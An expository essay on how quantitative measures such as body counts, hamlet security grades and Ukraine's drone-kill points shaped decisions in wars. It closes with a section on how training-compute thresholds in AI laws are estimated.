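In a reply published with the article, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that Mueller had underestimated Hanoi's stake in the war. Its leaders saw the South as part of their own country, so unification may have been a nearly absolute goal, while the United States had only a limited interest in the outcome. Betts thought American leaders had known all along that this difference might defeat them but hoped that Hanoi would be "reasonable". If he was right, Mueller's comparison with other wars is a weaker excuse for American leaders than it seems.

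Half a million dead might mean that an army is close to collapse or that its leaders will accept half a million more, so the body count could not show which was true. In 1969 the North Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap told an interviewer that the American figure of half a million communist dead was "quite exact". American military leaders used this to argue that the enemy was hurting, but Mueller suspected that Giap may have been trying to show how little the losses mattered to him.

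### Who chose the battles?

Hanoi also had considerable control over its losses. In May 1967 Enthoven told McNamara that the enemy had started the shooting in over 90 percent of company-sized firefights. He thought the enemy could probably hold its losses to about 2,000 a week no matter how many troops the United States sent. The Nixon administration's 1969 review of the war estimated that the enemy chose the time, place, type and length of three-quarters of the battles.

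Suppose communist units fight 20 battles a month and lose 350 soldiers in each, or 7,000 in all. If their replacements fall to 5,000, they can fight 14 battles and lose 4,900. Extra American patrols will not change this much if the enemy avoids them. The lower body count might look like a sign that the enemy is weakening, when its commanders have only decided to wait. According to HistoryNet, Daddis says the Americans could not tell whether the enemy was unable to fight or was waiting for better conditions.

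American casualties are consistent with communist control over the level of fighting. In Moïse's monthly figures, the worst months of the war for Americans were February and May 1968, when the communists launched the Tet Offensive and a second wave of attacks. Betts notes that after early 1969 the communists avoided contact, and their opponents could seldom force large communist units to fight.

The communists had only partial control over their losses. Bombing and artillery killed soldiers who had not chosen to fight, and 10 to 20 percent of those who walked south reportedly died on the way, mostly of malaria. The communists also chose to launch the Tet Offensive, which killed perhaps 30,000 of them and crippled the Viet Cong. North Vietnamese regulars then had to take over most of the large-scale fighting. Betts thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that the United States and South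 Vietnam then won the war against the guerrillas. Attrition did serious damage, but North Vietnam could slow its losses and rebuild while American troops went home.

### Ukraine's points for drone strikes

Ukraine now rewards units for hits on the enemy, but asks for much better evidence. Under the Army of Drones Bonus program, units earn points and spend them on drones and other equipment in an online store. In 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who ran the program, told *The Guardian* that the reward for killing a Russian soldier had doubled from 6 points to 12. The Defense Ministry has kept adjusting the values. On 4 December 2026 it announced that short-range air defense units would earn five times as many points for hitting a jet-powered Geran drone as for an ordinary piston-engine Shahed-type drone (Laichter 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing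 jet drones*).

The rewards are substantial. Delo.ua, a Ukrainian business site, reports that more than 400 units used points to order equipment worth 33 billion hryvnias in under a year. In November 2026 the news agency Ukrinform reported that the National Guard had accumulated more than 1.7 million points, worth $195 million, or about $115 each.

Units have to support their claims with video. Yuzhny Federalny, a Russian outlet that calls the program barbaric, cites *The Washington Post* as reporting that each claim needs at least two independent recordings. An officer could not satisfy headquarters by just radioing in 250 kills. Video can also help reviewers identify what a unit hit, which is easier when the targets are tanks, drones and uniformed soldiers than when they are guerrillas dressed like farmers.

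Video of a hit does not show whether it brings Ukraine closer to its aims in the war. The program publishes totals for points and purchases, but analysts can't use them to separate its effect on the fighting from the effects of other changes at the front. A unit that keeps a road open by scaring off attackers may have little to film. The program also gives more equipment to units that score well, which helps if they are the most skilled but not if they just have easier targets.

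The ministry can correct a bad incentive by changing the points, provided it knows what each target is worth. Suppose a crew can shoot down either one jet drone or four ordinary drones in a night. If every drone earns one point, the crew will go after the four. If the jet drone earns five points, the crew will switch, because the four ordinary drones earn only four in total. This change protects more people if a jet drone would do six times the damage of an ordinary one. If it would do only three times the damage, the crew scores higher but the city suffers more damage.

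## What happened when hamlet scores guided the bombing?

The body count gave little idea of who controlled the countryside. To track that, the United States and South Vietnam relied from 1967 on the Hamlet Evaluation System, which used regular reports to rate the security of South Vietnamese hamlets, the clusters of homes that made up villages. Air planners later used the ratings to help decide where to bomb. A computer had rounded the ratings to whole grades, which decades later allowed two economists to estimate the bombing's effects.

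### How advisers rated a hamlet

At first, American district advisers gave each hamlet a letter from A to E. Two studies in 1968 found that the letters did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the US government hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. The revised version began in July 1969 and used 169 questions about security, politics and the economy (Dell and Querubin 2017, *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*).

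The senior adviser in each district was an Army officer who lived there with a small staff. The median district had 36 hamlets, according to Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*. They compare the adviser's job to that of a sheriff in a small American county trying to identify its dangerous neighborhoods.

According to the manuals in the National Archives' *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) Basic Master File, 1969*, advisers visited hamlets, kept a card on each one and copied their answers onto a form every month. They reported enemy attacks monthly and slower-changing matters, such as schooling, quarterly. The quarterly pages arrived with the previous answers already printed, and advisers crossed out only those that had changed. If an overworked adviser left a page unmarked, it was therefore recorded as showing no change.

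A more senior adviser in the province could comment on the reports but not change the answers. Staff in Saigon then needed about 12 person-days to review a normal month's forms. With more than 10,000 hamlets and an eight-hour day, that is about 35 seconds per hamlet. In that time a reviewer could spot a missing answer but would rarely catch a wrong one.

### From 169 questions to one letter

The computer first gave each hamlet an equal chance of belonging to any of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). It then adjusted those chances using Bayes' rule, which raises the chance of a class if the reported answers are common among hamlets of that class.

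Suppose there are only two questions, and the adviser reports that nobody saw armed guerrillas and that police stayed overnight. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Class | Points | Chance of no guerrillas seen | Chance of police overnight | Chance of both answers | Updated chance of this class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 90% | 90% | 81% | 60% |
| B | 4 | 80% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
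| C | 3 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 7% |
| D | 2 | 30% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| E | 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |

The last column divides each class's chance of both answers by the total for all five classes, so that the updated chances add up to 100 percent. The computer multiplied each class's points by its updated chance and added the results. Here the sum is 4.46, which rounds to 4, or a B.

The designers got the real probabilities by surveying field officers, whose answers varied widely. They threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. Small differences of opinion could change a hamlet's grade if its score was near a cut-off. If the officers had thought police stayed overnight in 10 percent of C hamlets instead of 20 percent, the hamlet would have scored 4.52 and received an A.

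Multiplying the chances also assumes that the answers are independent within each class, much as Kaysen did when he multiplied his six unfavorable factors. If guerrillas stay away because the police are there, the rule counts nearly the same evidence twice.

The actual system calculated separate scores for 19 topics, including enemy political activity, education and land ownership. It rounded each score, then combined the scores two or three at a time. To combine two, it averaged them and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 became a 4.

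Combining each hamlet's scores into one letter grade removed much of the detail. A hamlet with a 5 for its own defenses and a 3 for enemy activity could get the same grade as one with a 4 for both. Scores of 3.51 and 4.49 both became a B, while 4.51 became an A. Planners saw only the overall grade for each hamlet, because the computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores.

### Bombing on either side of a cut-off

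Regional commanders planned more than half of the air strikes in South Vietnam in advance rather than in response to real-time intelligence, and they had a quota of flights to allocate. Before 1968 planners had to answer detailed questions about each strike, but the military cut back this process as the air war grew. The factors planners considered included hamlet grades, enemy movements and the position of friendly troops.

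Dell and Querubin compared hamlets that scored just above and just below a rounding point, a method economists call regression discontinuity. A hamlet that scored 4.49 should be almost identical to one that scored 4.51, so if the first receives more bombs and then does worse, the bombs are the likely reason. Comparing all bombed hamlets with the rest would be misleading, because commanders tended to bomb places where guerrillas were already strong.

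They first had to reconstruct the unrounded scores. The advisers' answers survived on computer tapes that lawyers had subpoenaed for a lawsuit involving IBM, and the officers' probabilities turned up in uncataloged papers at Fort McNair in Washington. The main sample covers about 12,200 hamlets in 2,265 villages from 1970 to 1972. Each hamlet appears once, when its score first came near a cut-off.

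Falling just below a cut-off raised a hamlet's share of months with an air or artillery strike near people's homes by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, when the average was 28 percent. Over the whole period until the US withdrawal, the average was 26 percent and the difference was 4.4 points. The difference varied by grade.

| Cut-off | Monthly chance of a strike just above | Monthly chance just below | Share of the sample near this cut-off |
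|---|---|---|---|
| A/B | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| B/C | 25% | 30% | 46% |
| C/D | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| D/E | 55% | Nearly 75% | 3% |

Before the computer scored them, the two groups had been alike apart from a few small economic differences, such as access to food other than rice, and had seen similar rates of guerrilla attacks on troops since 1964. During a trial in 1969, officials did not circulate the computer's scores, and a hamlet's side of the cut-off made no difference to later strikes. The economists also found no immediate difference in ground operations, naval attacks or development teams, so air strikes probably explain what happened next.

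### More guerrillas and weaker local government

The estimates below compare a hamlet that had no strikes with one that had the average number until the United States withdrew. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated effect of average bombing, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present | 19% | +15 | +4 to +26 |
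| Local guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
| Viet Cong political organization active | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 | −40 to −1 |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
| People active in noncommunist civic groups | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

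Every effect in the table points toward a stronger insurgency or a weaker government, but the sizes are very uncertain. Crossing a cut-off changed the share of months with strikes by only 4.4 percentage points, and the estimated effect on guerrilla squads implies that crossing one raised the chance of a squad being present by about 4.5 points. The economists had to scale this up about sixfold to get the effect of average bombing, which is valid only if later strikes do roughly as much harm as the first.

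The guerrilla squads are important because their members were part-time fighters from the village. An increase in regular Viet Cong units might only have meant that soldiers had moved in from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin also found little sign that bombing one village improved security in its neighbors, which would be expected if seeing the damage frightened people into opposing the guerrillas.

The economists think anger over civilian casualties was probably the main reason. Half the bombs from a typical F-105 landed more than 447 feet from the target, so a strike aimed at guerrillas could easily hit people living nearby. The economists found that bombing had no significant effect on hamlet population, though some strategists had hoped it would drive peasants into the cities, where the government could control them more easily.

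These results apply to hamlets where the grade determined whether commanders bombed. Commanders with good intelligence about a Viet Cong headquarters would have bombed it whatever the grade, and those strikes may have worked better.

### The Army and the Marines

The same economists also compared hamlets near the border between two military regions. The Marines, who commanded the northern region until March 1970, put small units in villages, worked with local forces and built schools and clinics. The Army commanded the region to the south and relied more on large raids and heavy firepower.

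Among 302 hamlets within 25 kilometers of the border, an armed Viet Cong presence was 56 percentage points less likely on the Marine side, and attacks on hamlets were 48 points less likely. Marine-side hamlets were also 24 points more likely to be in the group with good schooling. But the Viet Cong's political organization was about equally active on both sides, and the difference in a combined measure of security was too small to distinguish from chance.

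People in the Marine region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans. But only 13 of the hamlets near the border had taken part in the opinion survey, so this comparison uses hamlets up to 100 kilometers from it and loses much of the advantage of comparing neighboring hamlets.

This evidence is weaker than the bombing results because the two sides of the border differed in more than military strategy. The border followed older provincial boundaries, so the hamlets also had different provincial governments. The Marine side had more roads and more colonial-era military posts. Marine officers could spend a full year in combat positions, while Army officers usually spent six months. Dell and Querubin admit that they cannot rule out that such differences explain the results.

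They also cite the military historian Austin Long, who studied districts where the Army replaced a Marine division in 1967. People there became refugees five times as fast after the Army arrived. Long compared the same districts before and after the replacement, but the war around them may also have changed.

### An earlier study of the same ratings

Kocher and colleagues had already used the ratings to argue that bombing backfired. Their data covered just over 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969, before planners began using the new score. For each hamlet, they took the part of the rating that measured Viet Cong military presence and used pilots' reports to count bombing missions within two kilometers.

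Among hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 percent of those bombed in September were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed. Among hamlets under moderate Viet Cong control, 39 percent of the bombed ones had improved by December, compared with 50 percent of the others.

But commanders may have bombed the hamlets where they expected the most trouble. To deal with this, the political scientists held the September rating constant and used the July and August ratings to predict September's bombing. They then used the predicted bombing to explain control in December. This works only if the earlier ratings have no connection with control in December except through the bombing.

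Dell and Querubin consider that unlikely. For example, if the Viet Cong control a hamlet all autumn but the adviser misses them in September, the July and August ratings will help predict the December rating even without bombing. One version of the estimate also implies that bombing moved a hamlet 9.2 points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

A second method gave more believable results. The political scientists matched bombed hamlets with others that had similar populations, terrain and earlier ratings. Bombing made a contested hamlet about 9 percentage points more likely to be under Viet Cong control in December. As the political scientists acknowledge, matching cannot account for differences that the data don't record, so the later study is stronger evidence that the bombing caused the damage.

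### Could the advisers' ratings be trusted?

Both studies depend on reports that contemporaries and historians have heavily criticized. David Donovan, a former adviser, wrote in a memoir that busy officers left the reports to subordinates and inflated their answers to show progress. Dell and Querubin reply that the scores generally got worse over the years they studied, so his experience may not have been typical.

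Consistently inflated ratings would do little harm to these comparisons. If every adviser rated hamlets half a point too safe, the gap between bombed and unbombed hamlets would stay the same. Pepinsky similarly told The Cornell Daily Sun that his team needed only the changes in the ratings and was "probably underestimating" how ineffective the bombing was.

He may have been too confident about that. Random errors often hide an effect, but they can also exaggerate one. If commanders knew a hamlet was more dangerous than its July rating indicated, they would be more likely to bomb it, and its December rating might be worse only because the adviser had since recognized the danger.

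The cut-off method avoids most of this problem because hamlets on either side of a cut-off had similar answers. Advisers also could not deliberately place a hamlet on one side, since the probabilities were secret and the calculation needed a mainframe. But an adviser who learned that a hamlet had dropped from A to B might have looked harder for guerrillas there. These advisers also supplied the economists' main record of strikes, whereas Kocher and colleagues could use the pilots' reports.

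Dell and Querubin therefore checked other sources. Military records show more American operations and attacks around heavily bombed hamlets over the following years, which suggests that commanders also saw security getting worse. In surveys by South Vietnamese interviewers, residents of hamlets just below a cut-off reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the police as less effective. South Vietnamese officials kept the rating system running for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effect of bombing on security was about the same. The survey samples were small, but American advisers' reporting habits would not easily explain all of these results.

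### A low grade led to more bombing

Planners used the grade to estimate where bombing would be most effective. It was a reasonable, if rough, guide to where guerrillas might be, but it could not be used to predict whether bombing would weaken them. It left out how villagers would react, a factor much like the "x-factor" that Lansdale had urged McNamara to add to his list in 1962.

Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further bombing more likely. One of the 19 topics covered civilian casualties, property damage and refugees, so a strike that destroyed homes could lower the hamlet's grade directly, even before any villagers joined the guerrillas. Advisers recorded some of this harm, but it reached the planners as part of a letter grade, and a lower grade marked the hamlet as a better target.

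Economists later used the same records to measure the damage, including some of what Lansdale had in mind. Nobody could quantify villagers' feelings, but advisers had recorded whether a village had a guerrilla squad, whether it paid taxes and whether people joined civic groups. The economists also relied on the cut-offs created by rounding scores to letter grades. Planners would have had a better description of a hamlet from a score of 4.49 than from a B, but without rounding there would have been no cut-off to study.

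## Did quantitative analysis fail in Vietnam, or was it ignored?

The standard charge against McNamara is that he trusted the numbers and so failed to see that the United States was losing. The journalist David Halberstam wrote the most influential version in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972). The charge is still current. The Kirkus review of a 2025 biography, *McNamara at War*, opens with "the blind hubris of waging war by the numbers".

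Analysts in McNamara's department reported in 1967 that attrition was unlikely to succeed. By then, McNamara had privately doubted the war for more than a year. Anyone who blames quantitative analysis for the American failure in Vietnam has to explain why some of the officials who worked most closely with it were so pessimistic.

### How good are the stories?

Halberstam described a briefing that a Marine colonel gave McNamara in Da Nang in 1965. The colonel was using a model of the terrain when McNamara interrupted and restated the situation in figures. The colonel switched to percentages for the rest of the briefing, and Jack Raymond of *The New York Times* started laughing and had to leave the tent. McNamara later told Raymond that the colonel was one of the finest officers he had ever met.

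This story at least has a named witness, but Halberstam's book has no footnotes, and he chose not to list the roughly 500 interviews he said he conducted. Even if he got every detail right, the story is about the kind of briefing McNamara liked and is weak evidence of what he concluded from the figures. Publishers Weekly reports that Philip and William Taubman found in their biography, *McNamara at War*, that McNamara had decided by late 1965 that the war was unwinnable.

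The evidence for Lansdale's "x-factor" is weaker. Rufus Phillips, who had served under Lansdale in Saigon and remained his friend, published the story 46 years after the meeting, and it gives only Lansdale's side. It may well be true, but a storyteller would be most tempted to add the detail that most damages McNamara, that he erased the entry.

*Lessons Of Vietnam* (The Friday Times, 2022) retells another favorite story, a joke in which officials in 1969 fed a Pentagon computer the population, output and weapons of the United States and North Vietnam and asked when America would win. The computer answered, "You won in 1964!" Army colonel Harry Summers included the joke in his book *On Strategy* as a bitter story that went around late in the war. It is good evidence of what people thought of the analysts, but not that anyone ran such a calculation.

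A remark McNamara made on his first visit to Vietnam, in 1962, is better evidence for his critics. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who worked in Kennedy's White House, quoted him in 1965 as saying, "Every quantitative measurement we have shows we're winning this war." Many of those measurements came from South Vietnamese officials who had strong incentives to report success, so the critics' charge is largely fair for the early years.

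### Where the analysts worked

Enthoven and Smith replied in *How Much Is Enough?* that hardly anyone had applied systems analysis to the war's strategy. *Too Little McNamara?*, Barrett's review of the book for *Time*, quotes their complaint that no one "insisted on systematic efforts to understand, analyze or interpret the war". When Enthoven offered informal studies, the Joint Chiefs dismissed them.

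Enthoven had said much the same while still in office. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968), he described flying to Hawaii about once a month in 1966 to check whether factories were producing enough bombs for Vietnam. His office worked mainly on future forces and supplies, but he thought analysis should extend to military operations, where it "doesn't come in at all now, or doesn't come in very much". In American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, he later told an interviewer that Westmoreland didn't think he needed a scientific evaluation of which operations worked. Enthoven compared him to surgeons who fear that a careful study might find their surgery ineffective.

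Blaming failures on too little analysis is convenient for an analyst. When asked whether the method had ever led the country astray, Enthoven said no. He admitted a "fairly minor" mistake in telling a Senate committee that large errors in weapons cost estimates had become much less likely. Within a year, many weapons cost far more than his department had projected.

Enthoven had a stronger argument in his office's work on missile defense. The Army calculated how well its interceptors would work against the Soviet missiles in official intelligence forecasts. But those forecasts assumed that the United States would build no defense, so the Army was in effect assuming that the Soviet Union would not respond to one. Enthoven's office repeated the calculation with various Soviet responses, such as decoys and multiple warheads, and found that they mattered more than almost anything else in dispute.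 He did not think anyone could put a meaningful probability on the response, so McNamara had to judge it himself, but he knew from the analysis how important that judgment was.

An equivalent study of Vietnam in 1965 would have examined how attrition would change if Hanoi sent more men or avoided battle. Enthoven's office did not produce such a study until the United States had more than 400,000 troops there.

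### The analysts' case against attrition

In January 1967 the office began a regular bulletin, the *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*. Thayer (1975) reprinted all fifty issues in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*. A paper in the May 1967 issue asked whether the military's emphasis on attrition was "practical or wise".

The analysts studied detailed accounts of 56 firefights from 1966. In 44 of them, or 79 percent, the enemy's choice of time, place or strength put the American commander at a disadvantage. They then read the Army's reports on 77 operations. Of the 3,215 enemy casualties they could classify, 62 percent occurred when the enemy sought the fight. They concluded that an enemy who found his losses unacceptable could fight less, and that attrition would then fail unless American tactics changed.

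The second figure is less certain than it looks because most reports on the 77 operations were too vague to establish how enemy casualties had happened. Of the 9,458 casualties, only 1,982 certainly came from fights the enemy had sought. Another 5,858 were unexplained, so the true share could be anywhere from 21 to 83 percent, depending on how many of those came from such fights. However, a separate Army study found that the enemy started 88 percent of the fights it examined, which supports the analysts.

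In September 1968 the office tried another method, comparing casualties with the number of operations and attacks over time. Changes in the number of American and allied operations had little or no connection with deaths on either side. The communist attack rate accounted for about 85 percent of the variation in both American and communist deaths. The extreme months of the Tet Offensive probably explain part of this close fit. But in July 1968 communist deaths fell sharply while allied operations continued at a very high level, as one would expect if the communists controlled the pace of the fighting.

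The paper called any strategy based on attrition "untenable" if the enemy kept this control. It estimated that communist forces could fight on for at least three more years at the loss rates of early 1968, which were among the highest of the war.

The CIA reached similar conclusions. *The Attrition of Vietnamese Communist Forces, 1968-1969* assumed communist losses of 350,000 a year from all causes. Another CIA study, from 1968, counted about 500,000 physically fit men North Vietnam could still draw from its civilian workforce. It also found that communist strength had risen by about 10,000 between January and the end of April, despite Tet. But the CIA warned in *The Attrition Study* that long-range estimates would mean little if Hanoi was gambling everything on winning that year.

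Senior officials had access to these findings. The office sent out about 350 copies of each bulletin, including to the White House and the command in Saigon, and Thayer estimated that between 500 and 950 people read it. In 1968, 52 of the 55 offices that replied to his questionnaire said the bulletin was useful, though one senior official in Saigon asked for "fewer simplistic constructs". But the first page stated that the bulletin was not an official publication and did not necessarily reflect McNamara's views, so a general could read that his strategy was untenable and still continue with it.

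### What McNamara told Johnson

McNamara had warned Johnson about a long war before most of the troops arrived. *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965* records that in mid-1965 he rejected both withdrawing and holding on with about 75,000 troops. He recommended a large expansion, but admitted that the war was "one of attrition" and would be "a long one". He wrote that it might test American endurance as much as Vietnamese, because in practice the United States could not take troops out once it had sent them.

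He also raised something close to Lansdale's factor, the feelings of the population. Some people argued that so many Americans would turn the South Vietnamese against their own government. McNamara wrote, "Whether these allegations are true, we do not know," but he recommended the expansion without finding out.

His forecasts soon grew more pessimistic. In October 1966, in *Actions Recommended for Vietnam*, he told Johnson that he saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon". The enemy's morale had not broken. He wrote that the communists appeared able to more than replace their losses, and he thought they were now trying to wear down America's will. He advised holding American forces at 470,000, according to *Key Texts From Pentagon's Vietnam Study*.

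The following spring Westmoreland and Admiral Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, asked for 200,000 more men. Westmoreland thought the war could last five years without them, three with half of them and two with all. Enthoven's office led the opposition inside the Pentagon. In a draft memorandum of 19 May 1967, McNamara told Johnson that granting the request could lead to "a major national disaster". He argued that the extra troops would make little difference, because the enemy controlled the pace of battle and North Vietnam could match any American increase.

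But McNamara also used the number his analysts distrusted most. He repeated Westmoreland's claim to have reached the crossover point, and reasoned that the existing force should therefore be able to keep the initiative. This was a clever argument against Westmoreland's request, but it was hard to reconcile with the claim that Hanoi could match any increase. The crossover claim also conflicted with other government figures. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, part of the department's secret history of the war, reports that the communists had lost nearly 25,000 men in the first 12 weeks of 1967, while nearly 29,000 had arrived from the North.

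Johnson settled on a troop level that summer, after McNamara visited Saigon. The approved figure comes from the Office of Air Force History, and the others from the May memorandum.

| Proposal | American troops in South Vietnam |
|---|---|
| Already planned | 470,000 |
| McNamara's limit, May 1967 | 500,000 |
| Approved, summer 1967 | 525,000 |
| Westmoreland's full request | 670,000 |

Westmoreland therefore got little more than a quarter of the increase he wanted. As with the Minuteman missiles, analysis helped McNamara resist the largest military request but did not establish the right number.

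He had much less success with the rest of the memorandum. He wanted Johnson to stop most of the bombing north of the 20th parallel, define the American aim more narrowly and push the Saigon government toward a settlement with the non-communist members of the Viet Cong's political front. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told the president that the paper went "a bit too far". McNamara called the reaction "dangerously strong" in his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), which Osnos quotes. *The Air War in North Vietnam*, another part of the secret history, concluded that the administration had avoided the difficult decision in the fight over bombing in those months.

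### Why did the war continue?

Quantitative analysis failed partly because its measures were poor. In *No Sure Victory* (2011), the historian Gregory Daddis argued that the Army collected data on almost everything without deciding which data mattered or how they related to its objectives, a broader problem than its obsession with the body count. An officer could find figures to support nearly any view of the war. In his memoir, McNamara still defended the principle of monitoring progress but said the government had done it very badly in Vietnam.

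This explains the optimism of 1962, and much of Westmoreland's in 1967, but not why McNamara stayed in a war he had lost faith in. In Stanford University's *Examining Robert McNamara’s double life* (2025), Philip Taubman quotes McNamara telling his aide John McNaughton in April 1966 that he wanted to order the troops out "so bad that I can hardly stand it". Taubman obtained a copy of McNaughton's diary, which recorded these doubts. He thinks McNamara stayed partly out of loyalty to Johnson and partly because he feared his resignation would encourage North Vietnam. McNamara also still believed that a communist victory would spread communism elsewhere.

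McNamara never told Johnson to withdraw. Even in his gloomy memorandum of May 1967, he promised "a successful outcome in a few years". Johnson therefore heard a milder version of what McNamara was telling his friends, and he can't take all the blame for ignoring it. The public heard something milder still. The New York Review objected in 1995 that McNamara's doubts had been public since the Pentagon Papers leaked in 1971, but the leak came too late for anyone voting in 1966 or 1968.

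The political explanation is strongest for 1965. H. R. McMaster, then an Army major, argued in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that Johnson escalated gradually to protect his domestic program and postpone hard choices. In McMaster's account, Johnson and McNamara misled Congress and the public, and the Joint Chiefs failed to press their own doubts. War games in 1964 had suggested that North Vietnam would respond to American bombing by sending more men south, but the results did little to change the plan.

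McMaster, however, thought McNamara's confidence in quantitative analysis made him too quick to dismiss military advice. His criticism reflects a lasting disagreement among historians, which the Washington Free Beacon's *In the Mind of McNamara* describes. Those who think the war was futile blame McNamara for getting into it and not getting out, while those who think it was winnable blame him for restraining the military. Evidence that analysts were right about attrition only partly supports the first group, because it can't show whether a different strategy would have worked.

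Some officials also had reasons to fight that did not depend on winning. In March 1965 McNaughton assigned percentages to the American aims: 70 percent to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20 percent to keep South Vietnam out of Chinese hands and 10 percent to give its people a better and freer life. The percentages were arbitrary, of the kind Yankelovich disliked, but McNaughton described the aims more frankly than officials did in most speeches. McGeorge Bundy put the chance of success as low as 25 percent, according to Small Wars Journal, but thought that "even if it fails, the policy will be worth it".

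Suppose an official thinks that withdrawing at once would do 60 units of harm to the United States' reputation, and that losing after a long fight would do only 50 because allies would see that it had tried. The war itself does 20 units of harm. With a 25 percent chance of success, the expected harm from fighting is 0.75 × 50 + 20 = 57.5, so the official fights. A colleague accepts the same odds but thinks losing later would be just as humiliating as withdrawing now. For the colleague, the expected harm from fighting is 0.75 × 60 + 20 = 65, so the colleague withdraws. Perfect information about enemy losses would not settle their disagreement, which is about how much a later defeat would hurt the country's reputation.

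Better figures could still have changed some minds. If the official in the example had put the chance of success at 10 percent, fighting would have cost 65, more than withdrawing. The cost of the war also grew far beyond what anyone had estimated in 1965. McNamara, who had made the services defend their assumptions about bombers and missiles, wrote in his memoir that he should have forced a full debate about the assumptions behind the strategy in Vietnam.

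### Assessment without a single total

Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and former Marine officer, thought the problem was how headquarters combined its data. In *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), he compared how the United States assessed its campaigns in Vietnam and Afghanistan. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he objected that headquarters chose variables because they were easy to count, units reported them inaccurately and inconsistently, and officials misread the totals.

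The last problem would remain even if every report were correct. Suppose ten districts each have 40 attacks a month. In five, attacks fall to 20 because guerrillas have taken over and have less need to fight. In the other five, they rise to 60 because troops have finally moved in. The total is still 400, so headquarters sees no change. An officer looking at a single district could easily make the worse mistake of treating the fall as progress.

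Connable proposed "contextual assessment" instead, in which commanders would explain in writing what was happening in their areas, using numbers where they helped. Each higher headquarters would add its own assessment and keep the reports from below, so a reader in Washington could trace a general claim back to a particular place. According to Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), the command in Afghanistan had changed its assessment process by the time the study appeared.

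Written reports would have preserved much of what the hamlet grades and the body count lost. But a commander willing to inflate a count to win promotion could also write a misleadingly optimistic report, and a phrase like "fragile but improving" is harder to check than a number. A president trying to compare South Vietnam's 44 provinces would also soon want a summary of the reports, which would lose some of the context again.

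Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America’s Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, drew the opposite lesson from the same two wars, arguing that commanders in Afghanistan paid too much attention to enemy activity and should adopt something like the Hamlet Evaluation System. The later work on bombing showed that such ratings can be useful for studying a war but could do harm when used to choose targets.

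Professional judgment without much analysis also had a poor record. Enthoven's favorite example was the B-70 bomber. Air Force generals had spent their careers building bombers that each flew higher, faster and farther than the last, and they wanted another even though Soviet missiles could destroy it on the ground. Officers also compared NATO and the Warsaw Pact by counting divisions. Enthoven's office counted soldiers, tanks and guns instead and found them roughly equal. He thought the exaggerated Soviet lead had discouraged NATO from improving its conventional forces by making the task look hopeless.

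Military judgment about Vietnam was no more reliable. In January 1967 Sharp proposed a much wider bombing campaign and predicted that it would require no extra flights and lose fewer aircraft. In July 1965 General Wallace Greene, the commandant of the Marine Corps, had told Johnson that the war would take five years and 500,000 troops. His estimate was far more candid than anything Johnson told the public, but still too optimistic. The United States sent more than 500,000 troops, and five years later it was withdrawing them without having won.

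Experienced men could also disagree widely about simple facts. Moïse gives the example of South Vietnamese soldiers who existed only on paper. Westmoreland thought they might make up 10 percent of the army's official strength. John Paul Vann, an American adviser who knew the country well, thought it was 20 percent. With an official strength of 600,000, their estimates would have differed by 60,000 men.

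## What does a compute threshold in AI law measure, and what does it miss?

Lawmakers who regulate advanced AI have much the same problem McNamara had with deterrence. They can't measure how much harm a model could do, and they have to act before they can learn the answer from events. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

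In all three places, a developer that exceeds the threshold may still train and sell the model but has extra duties. These include reporting accidents and, in some cases, testing the model for dangerous abilities.

### Counting the operations

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict what comes next. It then does about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust them. That makes six in all:

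training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the EU's main threshold of 10^25 and less than half the 10^26 threshold in the two American laws.

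A developer can also estimate the total from its hardware. If 16,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and run for 70 days at 40 percent of that speed, they do about 3.9 × 10^25 operations. At 35 percent, the total would be 3.4 × 10^25, which is on the same side of both thresholds. The developer could be wrong by a factor of two and still know which rules apply, whereas Westmoreland needed to know his error rate to within a few percentage points to tell whether he had reached the crossover point.

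Larger errors are possible with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. If such a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, and it learns from 20 trillion tokens, the correct estimate is 6 × 10^24 operations. Counting every parameter would give 1.2 × 10^26 and put the model above both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds instead of below them.

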